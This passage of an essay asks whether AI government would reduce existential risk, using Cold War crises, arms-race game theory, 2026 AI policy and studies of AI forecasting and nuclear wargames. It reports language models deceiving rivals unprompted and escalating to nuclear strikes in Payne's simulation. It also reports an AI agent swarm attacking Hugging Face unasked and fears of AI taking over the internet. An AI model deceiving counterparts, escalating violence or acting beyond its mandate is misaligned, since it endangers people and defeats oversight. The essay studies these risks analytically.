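In November 1983, NATO held a command exercise called Able Archer 83, in which its headquarters practised the steps from a conventional war to the release of nuclear weapons. Soviet leaders already feared a surprise attack. Since 1981, their intelligence services had run Operation RYaN, in which officers abroad looked for signs of one, such as lights burning late in defence ministries. According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, officers sent alarming reports that they did not believe themselves, because Moscow had asked for such reports. During the exercise, the Soviet Union put nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. Leonard Perroots, the American general in charge of air force intelligence in Europe, advised against raising the Western alert in response, and the exercise ended peacefully. An official American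 review in 1990 concluded that the officers involved had acted correctly by instinct, without understanding the danger.

Historians disagree about how close the two sides came to war. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), Simon Miles argues from Eastern bloc archives that Soviet leaders never thought an attack was imminent. If he is right, the episode is weaker evidence about the risk of war than people often think, though it still shows how an intelligence service can repeat its leaders' own fears back to them.

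Better judgement could help more directly here than with any other failure. A good forecaster would have asked how often lit windows precede an attack, and would have discounted reports that officers had a reason to exaggerate. The forecaster would have needed leaders to listen, but not the power to decide. Humans also sometimes judged well in 1983. Six weeks earlier, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had dismissed a false warning of American missiles.

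### Short time horizons

In 2006, California's governor, Arnold Schwarzenegger, began spending more than $200 million on preparations for a pandemic, including three mobile hospitals, 2,400 ventilators and 50 million protective masks. In 2011, after a recession, the state stopped paying to maintain them, which saved about $5.8 million a year. It later gave the hospitals away. Reveal and the *Los Angeles Times* reported this in March 2020, when the state was short of ventilators for Covid-19 patients. Covid-19 was not an existential threat, but an engineered disease might be, and preparing for one also requires spending money every year on something that may never happen.

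California's officials already knew that pandemics occur. Their problem was that voters seldom reward prevention. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American election results with disaster spending and found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparation. They estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 of later damage.

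An AI adviser could publish such figures, but politicians would still face the same voters. Delegating some decisions might help more. Many countries let independent central banks set interest rates because governments facing an election are tempted to overheat the economy, and a legislature could similarly give an AI system a protected budget for biological defence. The legislature would have to keep supporting this, even through the next recession. It could also give the budget to a human agency, so politicians' short time horizons are a reason to delegate some decisions, but not specifically to AI.

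### Reckless or malevolent leaders

On 26 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Fidel Castro wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, urging him to destroy the United States with nuclear weapons if it invaded Cuba. Khrushchev replied that Castro had proposed a first strike, which would have started a thermonuclear world war. Thirty years later, Castro told Robert McNamara, the former American defence secretary, that he had expected Cuba to be totally destroyed.

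His forecast was probably correct, so even a perfect forecast would have told him little he didn't already know. The danger came from what he was willing to sacrifice. The world was safer because Khrushchev controlled the missiles and had different priorities, which is an argument for dividing power over terrible weapons among several people. Handing government to AI would take such decisions away from reckless leaders, as long as they didn't choose the AI's aims. If they did, an obedient AI could be worse than a human government, because it would include no one like Perroots to hold back.

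### Conflict between rational states

In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, a committee of American scientists under Robert Oppenheimer advised against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. President Truman approved work on the bomb the following January, after a meeting of about seven minutes in which he asked whether the Russians could make one and his advisers said they could. The United States tested its first thermonuclear device in 1952 and the Soviet Union tested a comparable one in 1955, which left each country facing a far more destructive enemy.

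Truman's main belief was true. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or as weakness, and would have continued its own programme either way. Against such an opponent, Truman had good reason to build the bomb even if he would have preferred a world without it. Better forecasts by either government would not have removed that reason.

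### The Montreal Protocol

Human governments have also handled a global danger well. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required richer countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. As the science improved, they tightened this to a full phase-out. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and a scientific assessment for the UN published in 2023 found that countries had eliminated nearly 99 per cent of the banned substances. It projected that the ozone over Antarctica would recover by about 2066.

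The governments that signed the Montreal Protocol acted decades before most of the harm would have occurred, which is evidence that democracies and dictatorships can sometimes plan ahead together. They also changed each other's incentives by restricting trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside and by having richer members pay poorer ones to switch to substitutes. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett argues that the trade restrictions were essential because they made joining worthwhile for a country that would otherwise have let the others bear the cost.

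Ozone depletion was an easier problem than nuclear weapons because a small number of companies made most of the CFCs, substitutes turned out to be affordable, and CFCs gave no country a military advantage. The protocol therefore does not show that human governments could abolish nuclear weapons, but it does narrow the premise that flawed human government causes existential risk. Human government fails most dangerously where countries are military rivals and nobody can punish a country that breaks its word.

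### Why a perfect adviser would still recommend arming

A simple game shows why rivalry between states is hard to end through good judgement. Two states each choose whether to arm or show restraint. The numbers rank the outcomes for each state, with higher numbers being better. In the last column, an outside authority imposes a penalty of 2 on any state that arms.

| Choices | Payoffs to A and B | Payoffs with the penalty |
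|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A arms alone | 4, 1 | 2, 1 |
| B arms alone | 1, 4 | 1, 2 |
| Both arm | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

Without the penalty, state A does better by arming, whatever B does. If B restrains itself, A gets 4 by arming and 3 by restraint. If B arms, A gets 2 by arming and 1 by restraint. The same is true of B, so both arm and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both showed restraint.

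Suppose each state has a perfect adviser, which knows every fact and predicts the other state's choice without error. If the adviser serves the state that employs it, it will still recommend arming, because arming is better for that state whatever the other does. The adviser may add that a treaty would benefit both states, but once they have signed one, it will recommend breaking the treaty.

With the penalty, restraint becomes the better choice whatever the other side does, even for an ordinary, self-interested government with mediocre advisers. If B restrains itself, A gets 3 by restraint and 2 by arming. If B arms, A gets 1 by restraint and nothing by arming. The states lacked enforcement, so an argument for AI government that relies on this kind of conflict must propose an authority over states, not just a wiser government within each one.

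The penalty has to be likely as well as large. In this game, arming never gains a state more than 1, so the expected penalty must exceed 1. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, a penalty of 2 has an expected value of 1, which is not enough to deter states reliably. With a penalty of 10, inspectors would need to catch just over 10 per cent of violations. AI might help to verify treaties by raising the detection rate, without any transfer of power to it.

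States can sometimes enforce restraint themselves when they deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose each promises to restrain itself until the other arms, and then to arm permanently. A state that cheats gains one unit of benefit this year and loses one unit in every later year. Restraint is then worthwhile if the state values each year at least half as much as the year before it. Cold War arms treaties worked partly like this. More patient governments would find such restraint easier to sustain, so impatience makes arms races harder to prevent. But the threat of future retaliation does not deter a state that can win permanently with one year's lead, and many people expect superintelligence to give such a lead.

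A government that cared equally about both populations would also behave differently. It would maximize the sum of the two payoffs, which is higher under restraint whatever the other side does (6 against 5 if the other side restrains itself, 5 against 4 if it arms). Two states ruled by impartial AIs would therefore both restrain themselves. If only one state adopted such a ruler, its people would get 1, the worst payoff in the game, while their armed rival got 4. Impartiality therefore makes AI government attractive for the whole world but gives each country a reason not to adopt it first.

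### The singleton and the vulnerable world

A singleton would be the most complete form of authority over states. *What Is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2006) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent threats to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory. A singleton could be an AI, a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a strong set of global rules with effective enforcement. An AI singleton would end the arms game by making the penalty unavoidable.

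Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives a more general reason for wanting such an authority. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may also hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make its devastation extremely likely, unless it leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that some would cause mass destruction if they could.

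Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Some people would have done it, and even wise governments on good terms with each other could not have prevented every case without watching everybody. A different black ball would give powerful states a reason to strike first, as in the arms game. Preventing the easy bomb would require preventive policing inside every country, while preventing a first strike would require authority over governments. He illustrates the policing with a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear while software and officials watched for forbidden activity.

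The hypothesis is conditional, and Bostrom does not claim to know that the urn contains a black ball. He also sets the threshold for devastation at the death of roughly 15 per cent of the world's population, a loss that civilisation might survive. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if no technology makes existential catastrophe likely.

Global enforcement could itself cause an existential catastrophe. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that totalitarian regimes have ended partly because their people could see that life was better in rival states and could sometimes escape to them. A world government would have no rivals. Caplan guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance of a totalitarian world government lasting a thousand years. The surveillance needed to find an easy bomb would also help such a regime find its opponents, and AI would let it do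 so with fewer people. ARI, an American policy group, warns that AI able to match people at most government tasks could monitor an almost limitless amount of data and "supercharge state power".

An older objection is that a world state would govern badly. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant feared that laws would lose their force as a government's territory grew, until a "soulless despotism" collapsed into anarchy. Better administration, by machines or people, might make laws enforceable across a large territory. But if every country had to follow the same policy, nobody could tell how much better another would have worked.

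Defenders of global enforcement can reply that it need not cover everything. The Montreal Protocol punished trade in a short list of chemicals and left its members otherwise independent. A body with power only over nuclear warheads, or over the largest computing centres, would be far less dangerous than a world ruler, and creating it would mean granting limited authority rather than handing over government. However, even a narrow body must be able to defeat or seriously hurt a nuclear power that defies it, or its penalties will not deter one. The UN Security Council cannot do this now, because its five permanent members, all of them nuclear powers, can veto any action against themselves.

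### Why rival states would accept the same AI

The nearest historical parallel is the Baruch Plan of 1946. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear work, with inspections and punishments that no country could veto. The Americans would give up their own bombs once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union refused because it wanted the bombs destroyed first and distrusted a body in which America's allies would have a majority. Both sides could see the danger, but whichever side gave up power first would have had to trust the other.

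An AI ruler would raise the same problem of sequence. Macias assumes that it would have no national interest, but a company in some country has to build it. The rival country would want proof that the builders had not given it a hidden loyalty, and good behaviour in trials would not be enough. The two countries could build and inspect the system together, but they would then have to share the technology in which each wants to stay ahead.

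In 2026, the American and Chinese governments were competing over AI and disagreed about global rules for it. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping has promoted open-source AI and a larger Chinese role in global rules, while Donald Trump told other leaders in November that America opposed "any form of globalist regulation". A government that rejects shared rules for AI is unlikely to accept being governed by an AI it shares with other countries.

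States might still adopt an AI government one at a time, as Macias expects, but a rival that feared falling behind for good might attack before the first system was ready. Using the payoffs from the arms game, suppose that a successful deployment would leave the rival at 1 permanently, while sabotage would return both sides to the arms race at 2. The rival then gains from any sabotage that is sure to work, as long as carrying it out lowers its payoff by less than 1. A promise that the AI would treat everyone well would not remove this incentive, because nothing could make the stronger side keep that promise afterwards.

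Governments have considered preventive attacks on rivals before. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before its first test in 1964 but did not, and Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), expect rivals to sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, first with cyberattacks and then, if those fail, with strikes on data centres. They hope the threat of sabotage will deter such bids, much as the threat of retaliation deters nuclear attack. But progress in software is harder to recognise than a missile launch, so a state might attack too early because it overestimated its rival, or too late because it missed a breakthrough.

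Advocates of a decisive national lead in AI rarely explain how the other side would respond. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) raises this problem in response to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wants democracies to stay ahead in AI. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if America obtained an overwhelming advantage. This question matters even more for AI government, because a system meant to end existential risk could provoke a nuclear war before it began to govern.

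### The politics of AI in 2026

AI is a current test of human governments. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, without anyone asking them to. In September, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, partly because he feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, and that democracies coordinate limits on the pace of development and seek agreement with authoritarian states. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

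So ignorance of the danger was not the main obstacle. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, name competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and opposition from Trump as obstacles. Any company could slow down alone but would risk losing ground to the others, as in the arms game.

The American government's main response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump presented on 29 September ("super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI). Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the signatories as executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an external auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the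 results. The accord is not legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

The accord thus improves the chance of detecting bad conduct but adds no penalty for it, though other penalties exist. Baker Botts also says that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection regulator, is investigating leading AI companies, and that a new government task force is considering how existing liability laws apply to them. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says that the task force, announced on 4 October, is due to report within 120 days, by early February 2027.

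CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met the signatories on 3 December. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. These deadlines make it easier to see when a company breaks its promise, but missing one is still not illegal.

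Some developers have asked for stronger enforcement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Anthropic's head, Amodei, outlined a law with compulsory risk assessments, independent audits and limits on how fast AI could improve itself. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), he suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next. Anthropic voluntarily waits 14 days, as Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports, and it has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. This difference fits the arms game, in which a company accepts some restraint alone and considerably more if its rivals must do the same. OpenAI said that its own pause in September hurt it competitively, and it also wants common standards so that careful companies do not lose out.

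David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, has a less flattering explanation. He calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large laboratories can afford the fixed costs of compliance and small companies often cannot. Both explanations may be partly true, since a rule can protect both the public and the incumbents. Voluntary promises also have limits, even among companies that favour them. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that laboratories have let evaluators in but not given them an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets.

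The AI race is not entirely a failure of coordination, either. Amodei rejects a complete pause because authoritarian states might build AI first, but also because he values the benefits of AI and believes that companies can build it safely. Thezvi would like him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. If so, the missing piece is enforcement; otherwise, the dispute is partly about facts and values, which a penalty would not settle. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders take the opposite view from Amodei and have a bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

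Diplomacy between the United States and China has made more progress against mistaken beliefs than against rivalry. In September the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) likens the channel to a nuclear hotline. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models. Such a channel might have been useful during Able Archer, but it would not have changed Truman's decision about the hydrogen bomb.

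Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" but gives no details by which to judge it. The same week, the American government tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes Trump telling Xi that "as long as you and I are in charge" there would never be a problem. An assurance that depends on two leaders staying in power is a poor basis for existential security, which has to outlast them both.

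By the end of November, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Ya Libnan counted no new laws and no real enforcement. Eleven weeks is a short time for a legislature. Even the Montreal Protocol, which was quick by diplomatic standards, took more than two years from the discovery of the ozone hole, but ozone loss was not doubling within months. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. If his forecast of six to twelve months is about right, a response that is fast by the standards of most treaties could still come too late.

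According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This is the only point about military AI on which the two powers have reportedly agreed, and it counts against handing government to an AI. An AI government able to stop nuclear war would need authority over those operations, so its advocates would have to persuade both governments to give up one of the few safeguards they share.

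## Whether machines would judge better in a crisis

To stop a nuclear war, an AI government would have to work out what a hostile state was doing and respond, sometimes within minutes. Macias assumes that a superhuman AI would do this better than people because it would predict events better and find solutions that no human could. Predicting events and finding solutions are separate abilities, and good judgement also needs a third, which he takes for granted.

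Judgment in a crisis involves predicting what is happening or will happen, choosing the means most likely to achieve a given end, and choosing which ends to pursue and what to sacrifice for them. During Able Archer 83, Soviet leaders had to predict whether NATO would attack, judge whether putting aircraft on alert would deter an attack or provoke one, and decide how much to endanger everyone else for their own security. A leader can be good at one of these tasks and terrible at another. Castro, for example, correctly predicted that nuclear war would destroy Cuba and recommended it anyway. There is strong evidence that AI can match people at prediction, but little evidence that it can match them at choosing means and almost none that it can at choosing ends.

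### How AI forecasters compare with the best humans

In forecasting tournaments, participants give probabilities for questions that will soon be settled, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event happens, a forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 and a forecast of 20 per cent scores 0.64. Superforecasters, who earned the title through exceptional accuracy in earlier tournaments, set the human standard.

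AI systems caught up faster than tournament organizers expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports early results from its benchmark, ForecastBench, in which the best AI model scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081 (lower is better). The institute expected AI to match the superforecasters in late 2026. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, projected that AI would pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

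In a tournament that began that January, Metaculus compared a team of leading bots with a team of ten professionals on 99 questions. The bots trailed by an average of 1.25 points a question on Metaculus's scale, which could be luck. In the second quarter of 2025 they had trailed by 20 points. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. By July, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth.

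Each of these results has a weakness. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and compares newer AI systems with them by statistical extrapolation. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objects that the newer systems are competing against people who stopped taking part two years ago. Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters can see the market's price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of 527 entrants had reliably beaten that price. The best AI system and the superforecasters' median came closest, so their parity on these questions may partly mean that both stay close to the market price. Other claims of parity use questions whose answers were already known, and *AI forecasting in 2026* points out that those answers can leak into a model's research. Telling the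 Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, describes recent tournament wins as more like exhibition results than strict head-to-head contests.

Even so, by late 2026 the best AI forecasters were roughly level with the best humans on questions that resolve within months. This is more than Macias's premise needs, because an AI that matches superforecasters probably predicts better than most ministers do. AI is also much faster. *Tetlock Among the Machines* estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take the paper's author a week.

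In a crisis, unlike in a forecasting tournament, the other side is trying to mislead the forecaster. The top AI forecasters, like the top human ones, have also underestimated the speed of AI progress every year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, and that error matters for existential risk. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems, that year.

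### Predicting the effects of an action

A cabinet usually needs to know how the outcome would differ under each of its options. Astral Codex Ten distinguishes conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely one event is if another happens, from causal forecasts, which estimate what difference the first event makes. Suppose a cabinet asks an AI how likely war is if it raises the military alert. Governments tend to raise alerts when war is already likely, so the AI could correctly answer that war is more common after alerts, even if alerts prevent wars. A cabinet that took this as advice against raising the alert would leave its forces unprepared because it mistook a correlation for an effect.

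About a year before *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts interviewed for the article believed in late 2026 that AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. Forecasters can approach a causal forecast by making many conditional ones, holding other circumstances fixed. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, too many for a human team but feasible for an AI. Nobody has yet established how well this works, so the institute is testing it with Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations, because researchers can reload a saved game, change a single decision and see what difference it makes.

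Earlier experiments let AI choose policies as well as predict their effects. In *The AI Economist* (2020), Stephan Zheng and colleagues built a small simulated economy in which workers gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for money. The workers learned by trial and error how to earn more, while an AI planner learned to set their income tax rates to maximize equality multiplied by productivity. On that measure, the planner did 16 per cent better than a leading tax formula from economics, even though some workers learned to lower their tax by alternating between high and low incomes.

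Raphael Koster and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind ran an experiment with real people for *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022). Four players received unequal sums of money and chose how much to put into a shared fund, which grew before a rule divided it among them. An AI searched for the rule that most players would vote for. The rule it found rewarded players for the share of their own money they contributed, rather than the amount, and gave little to those who contributed a small share. A majority preferred it to the rules that humans had designed.

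In *LLM Economist* (2025), Seth Karten and colleagues gave both jobs to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Up to a hundred models played workers with incomes and backgrounds based on American census statistics, and another model proposed tax rates. Its taxes again produced higher welfare for the simulated workers than the standard formula did.

These experiments are good evidence that AI can find effective policies when people have stated the aim precisely and the AI can try thousands of options. Governments set taxes every year and can correct a bad rate, so giving AI a limited mandate in a field like tax is at least plausible. A nuclear crisis has no such precise aim and doesn't allow repeated attempts.

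### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The countries loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, one with more nuclear warheads and the other with a much larger army. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a race for minerals and a feared first strike.

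Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. It picked the action from 30 options, from complete surrender through diplomatic protest and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Both sides moved at once and saw each other's signals and actions only afterwards. Nuclear-level actions had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of going further than the model had ordered, and only the side responsible knew this was an accident.

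The models deceived each other without being instructed to. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time at low levels of conflict, which made it look trustworthy. At the middle levels, which involved nuclear weapons, its actions went further than its signals 70 per cent of the time. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time.

By Payne's count, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for military targets near the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. The count may be slightly too high, because it includes every option above a limited strike, and two of those only threaten a larger attack. Full-scale nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated the lesser attack or threat it had ordered. After a nuclear action, including a threat, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of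 the time.

No model ever chose any of the eight options for accommodation or withdrawal, even when it was losing badly. These options ranged from a symbolic concession to complete surrender. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their positions before the crisis, which it could do without conceding anything. This made up 6.9 per cent of all actions. When the models calmed a crisis, they used less force but didn't offer the other side anything.

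Deadlines reversed the results. Some scenarios could run for 40 turns, while others ended after 12 to 20, and whoever held more territory won. The table excludes games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 8 of 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 12 |

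GPT-5.2 was so restrained in games without a deadline that its opponents learned to ignore its threats. When there was a deadline, it used its reputation for restraint to surprise them. In one twelve-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's failure to act on an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. In another game, Gemini correctly wrote that its opponent's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but still predicted only a threat.

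The numbers are small, and if deadlines made no difference, chance alone would produce a reversal as large as Claude's or GPT-5.2's about 6 per cent of the time. The scenarios with deadlines also had more alarming stories, which may explain part of the change. The models' behaviour is firmer evidence than their wins. GPT-5.2's escalation typically peaked at moving nuclear weapons forward when there was no deadline, but between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning when there was one. A government that tested it only without deadlines would have badly underestimated how far it would escalate under one.

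### What the game rewarded

No humans played Payne's game, so nobody knows whether people would have behaved better under the same rules. A human who wanted to win might also have escalated, because the rules strongly favoured aggression. Each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. Deaths didn't affect the score. If both sides launched a full-scale attack on the same turn, the game ended in mutual destruction, but a side that launched alone could win outright. In the mineral race scenario, players were told that the winner would take everything, and in the feared first strike scenario, that whoever struck first would probably survive.

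The rules don't explain everything, because a losing model could have made a concession to slow the conflict, and none did. But they make it unsafe to conclude that a machine given responsibility for real lives would use nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of crises. Payne says the scenarios are deliberately artificial and that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding. He also writes that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. A complete handoff of government, though, would give those decisions to some AI system.

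In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), Reid Pauly studied records of American war games from the Cold War and found that the officials and experts who played them were mostly reluctant to use nuclear weapons. These results can be compared only loosely with Payne's, because his games had different rules.

*Human vs. Machine* (Max Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, working in teams, with language models simulating the same teams in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models agreed with the experts on many choices but could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected them significantly. The game had no nuclear options, so it cannot show how models and experts would differ over nuclear use. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run eight invented countries,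 with no human players for comparison. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, with nuclear strikes in rare cases. The models in both studies are now several generations old.

### Losing the game by avoiding war

Payne calls GPT-5.2 pathologically passive in games without a deadline, because it kept losing territory to avoid escalation. He suspects that training on people's ratings of its answers led it to favour restraint for its own sake. The prompts gave GPT-5.2 a contest to win, but it seems to have put avoiding nuclear war ahead of winning, which makes this one of the few pieces of evidence about which goals AI models choose.

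Restraint is the better aim for anyone worried about existential risk. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the alliance scenario, the game lasted all 40 turns, one side slowly lost a little territory, and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Two copies of Claude, in a different scenario, used nuclear weapons by turn 4 and finished the game by turn 7. GPT-5.2 kept the peace with its own copy but lost to models that escalated, like a state that shows restraint in the arms game.

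GPT-5.2's restraint ended, however, when a deadline made defeat certain. It then ordered nuclear strikes, though it tried to limit them to military targets. An AI that shows restraint only until it is about to lose would be least reliable in the crises where reliability matters most. The same is probably true of many human leaders, but anyone who advocates handing government to AI has to show that the AI would be better.

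### Asking the same question five times

In August 2026, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues published *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, a much larger test with a simpler design. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation in a crisis and the rest about arms control or the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country the model advised and added sentences to some versions, which produced 9,514 prompts. They ran each prompt five times on each of eight American and Chinese models, for about 380,000 responses. They were mainly interested in models as advisers, because seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control nuclear use.

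In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The share of answers recommending a nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended only a threat. No model recommended nuclear use in more than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude never did. The models were far more restrained here than in Payne's tournament, perhaps because the questions had no winner and no previous turns.

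Even a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons in each serious crisis would be high for a government, because crises recur. Suppose an AI government used them in 1.9 per cent of such crises, the highest rate in the benchmark, and faced one every two years. Its chance of using them within a century would be 1 − 0.981⁵⁰, or about 62 per cent. The experts wrote the scenarios to pose hard nuclear choices, so the benchmark's rate is not an estimate for real crises, but an AI government would have to be very reliable in each crisis to keep the risk low over a century.

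The models often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five runs matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Some of this variation arose because the researchers used a setting that leaves randomness in a model's answers. A government could turn the setting down, but more consistent answers wouldn't necessarily be better. Google's Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

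The models' answers varied more with the country each model was advising than with the wording. When the researchers added sentences telling the models that the state's survival was in danger and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike, the share of nuclear answers rose by 4 to 8 percentage points for three models and did not change significantly for the other five.

The benchmark has no human baseline either. Jensen and colleagues chose not to collect one because experts disagree so much that a fair sample would need many of them. Human advisers might also give different answers if they were asked the same question five times and couldn't remember their earlier answers. The multiple-choice format is also limiting, since a real adviser could suggest a private message to the other side or ask for more information. When the researchers repeated some escalation prompts with "None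 of the above" as an option, models chose it 19 per cent of the time, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them.

Developers have since released newer models than those in either test. A newer model might be more consistent and restrained, or better at deception. These results are therefore a reason to test each model before relying on it, but they don't predict how the next one will behave.

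### The false alarm of 1983

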